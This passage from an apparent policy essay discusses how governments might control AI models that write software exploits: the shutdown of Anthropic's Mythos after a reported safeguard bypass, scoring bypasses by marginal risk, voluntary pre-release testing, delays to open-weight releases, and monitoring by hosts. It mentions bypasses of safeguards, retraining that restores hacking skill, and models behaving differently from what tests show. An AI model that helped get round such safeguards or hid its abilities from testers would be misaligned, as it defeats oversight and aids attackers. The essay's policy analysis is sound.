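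Switching Fable off would have been more useful if someone had found a way to unlock all of its skill at writing exploits, but Amazon's report did not show one. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of that month in the government tests, was far behind even Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and GLM-5.3 did not arrive until August. A complete bypass would therefore have given attackers about two months' use of an ability they could not download.

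A government that wants to act quickly needs a way to tell these cases apart. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others can discover it. The first criterion measures marginal risk, so a bypass scores low if weaker models already offer the same help. By that measure, Amazon's method would not have justified a recall. But the companies that would draft the scale also sell the models, so somebody else should check the scores.

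The order hurt defenders more than attackers, because Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to organisations it trusted to do defensive work, and all of them lost it. The government could cut off access within hours because the model ran on one company's servers. It cannot do this with a model that people have already downloaded, so it is likely to act first against the models that are easiest to control, whether or not they add the most risk. Customers abroad also learned that Washington could withdraw an American model overnight. A British hospital that depends on AI now has a good reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, and the strongest of those are Chinese.

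### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed a much gentler one, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs officials to develop secret tests of models' cyber abilities and a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

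Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they offer it to other trusted partners. They can also choose those partners with the government's help. If a developer planned to give a model to power companies on 31 March, for example, officials could start testing it on 1 March. The public release might come much later. The order states that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

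The order also led to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, and it tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's original choice of partners tended to leave out such organisations. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who would pay. The service also warns that voluntary testing will leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the definition is too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

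R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the June action against Anthropic "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". This is a fair criticism of the policy, but not necessarily of its legality, because the Commerce Department was using export law and the disclaimer limits only the executive order's own section on model releases. The two approaches soon became hard to separate. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A company can legally refuse such a request, but it will hesitate to do so if the same government has just shut down a competitor's model.

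In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a further voluntary accord with the White House. No Chinese developer signed it. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. For cyber capability, the auditors could be useful if they check whether a company protects its weights from theft and monitors its vetted users, because outsiders now mostly have to take the companies' word for both.

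### Testing open-weight models before release

An American company that plans to publish a model's weights could use the same testing framework as a company with a closed model. Testing before release matters more for open weights because the developer cannot take them back once they are published. If officials find that the model writes working exploits, the developer can still keep the weights private or try to reduce that ability.

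Chinese developers are unlikely to hand unreleased models to an American intelligence agency. Western governments can still test some of them early, because the companies often sell access to a model before they publish it. UK AISI and CAISI did this with Kimi K3 in July. They had no power to stop its publication, but browser makers and hospitals can learn from such results what to prepare for. Further training can add hacking skill, as it did with GLM-5.3, so testers should also train a copy for hacking and measure its abilities.

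The European Union has the broadest legal claim. Its AI Act applies to foreign developers that put their models on the European market, and its duties for models with systemic risk also cover open-weight models. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw such a model and fine it for refusing. That gives a Chinese company with European customers some reason to cooperate before it publishes a model's weights, though a withdrawal after that would come too late. In Britain, AISI tests models but is not a regulator.

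### Delaying publication

Delaying the release of a model's weights works best when software makers have already written the fixes. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which is long enough for Microsoft's automatic service to update most business computers. It is also about as long as open-source maintainers took, on average, to patch the serious flaws they fixed. A flaw found on the first day of the delay might therefore be fixed just as the weights came out, leaving users no time to install the fix. A three-month delay would help far more people, but it would also hurt the company far more, because rivals release new models every few weeks.

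The US government could probably persuade American companies to delay releases, as it did with GPT-5.6, but attackers would use a Chinese model unless Chinese companies waited too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, concludes that China deliberately spreads open-weight models, with policy support and funding from the state, to make other countries dependent on them. If that is right, Z.ai and Moonshot may not be free to agree to long delays, and Western governments would have to negotiate with Beijing. China has its own reason to consider delays, because its hospitals and factories run much of the same vulnerable software.

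Other American proposals would promote open models rather than limit them. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House report also recommends building an American alternative. Such a model would have to be good at programming to win customers from Z.ai, and a model that programs well tends to be good at finding software flaws. American developers could weaken its ability to write exploits before releasing it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but someone would have to test how cheaply a buyer could restore that ability.

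### Limits on government use

In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

The House report of 20 November found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy, often where nobody could easily track them. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as examples. The committees' chairs want to keep such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, but removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

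These limits would apply to agencies, contractors and operators of important systems but not to criminals or foreign intelligence services, so they would do almost nothing to reduce attacks by people using Chinese models. They do address Saxe's worry about Chinese models running commands on American servers. The House report warns that such models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

A ban could weaken defence if it came before there was a good replacement. The report itself says that the US has no open-weight competitor at the price and performance customers want. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, closed American models blocked much of the work, and it used GLM-5.2 to finish. A contractor under a strict ban would not have had that option. An exception for investigating attacks on isolated machines would avoid most of this harm, as the 2017 exemption did for the Wassenaar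 controls.

### Limits on hosting and downloads

Governments could also order websites to remove a model's weights, or forbid cloud companies to run it. American export rules are poorly suited to this because they exclude published software and a Chinese model is an import. The Harvard Law Review essay discusses an executive order on foreign communications technology that the government designed for imports. The order was unsuitable for use against Anthropic but would suit a Chinese developer better. But the emergency powers law behind it does not allow controls on "informational materials", and a court might decide that published weights count as such.

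Removing a model's downloads would probably stop determined attackers no better than GitHub's removal of Artex did. It would also take the model away from researchers who study its weaknesses and from companies that cannot send confidential data to an outside service.

Limits on cloud companies could have more effect, because most small criminal groups would have to rent the hardware for a model as large as Kimi K3 or buy access from a company that runs it. That company can see how people use the model, but it may not check. When Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, none of the companies hosting it stopped them.

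Governments could require companies that host open-weight models to monitor for customers using them in attacks and close those customers' accounts, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their own models. A hospital could still use a model through a host or run it on its own machines, while an opportunistic criminal would have to find hardware or a careless host. Intelligence services have their own computers, so the rule would hardly affect them. The rule would also weaken as developers made capable models small enough to run on cheaper machines. Hosts in countries without the rule could still rent the same models to anyone.
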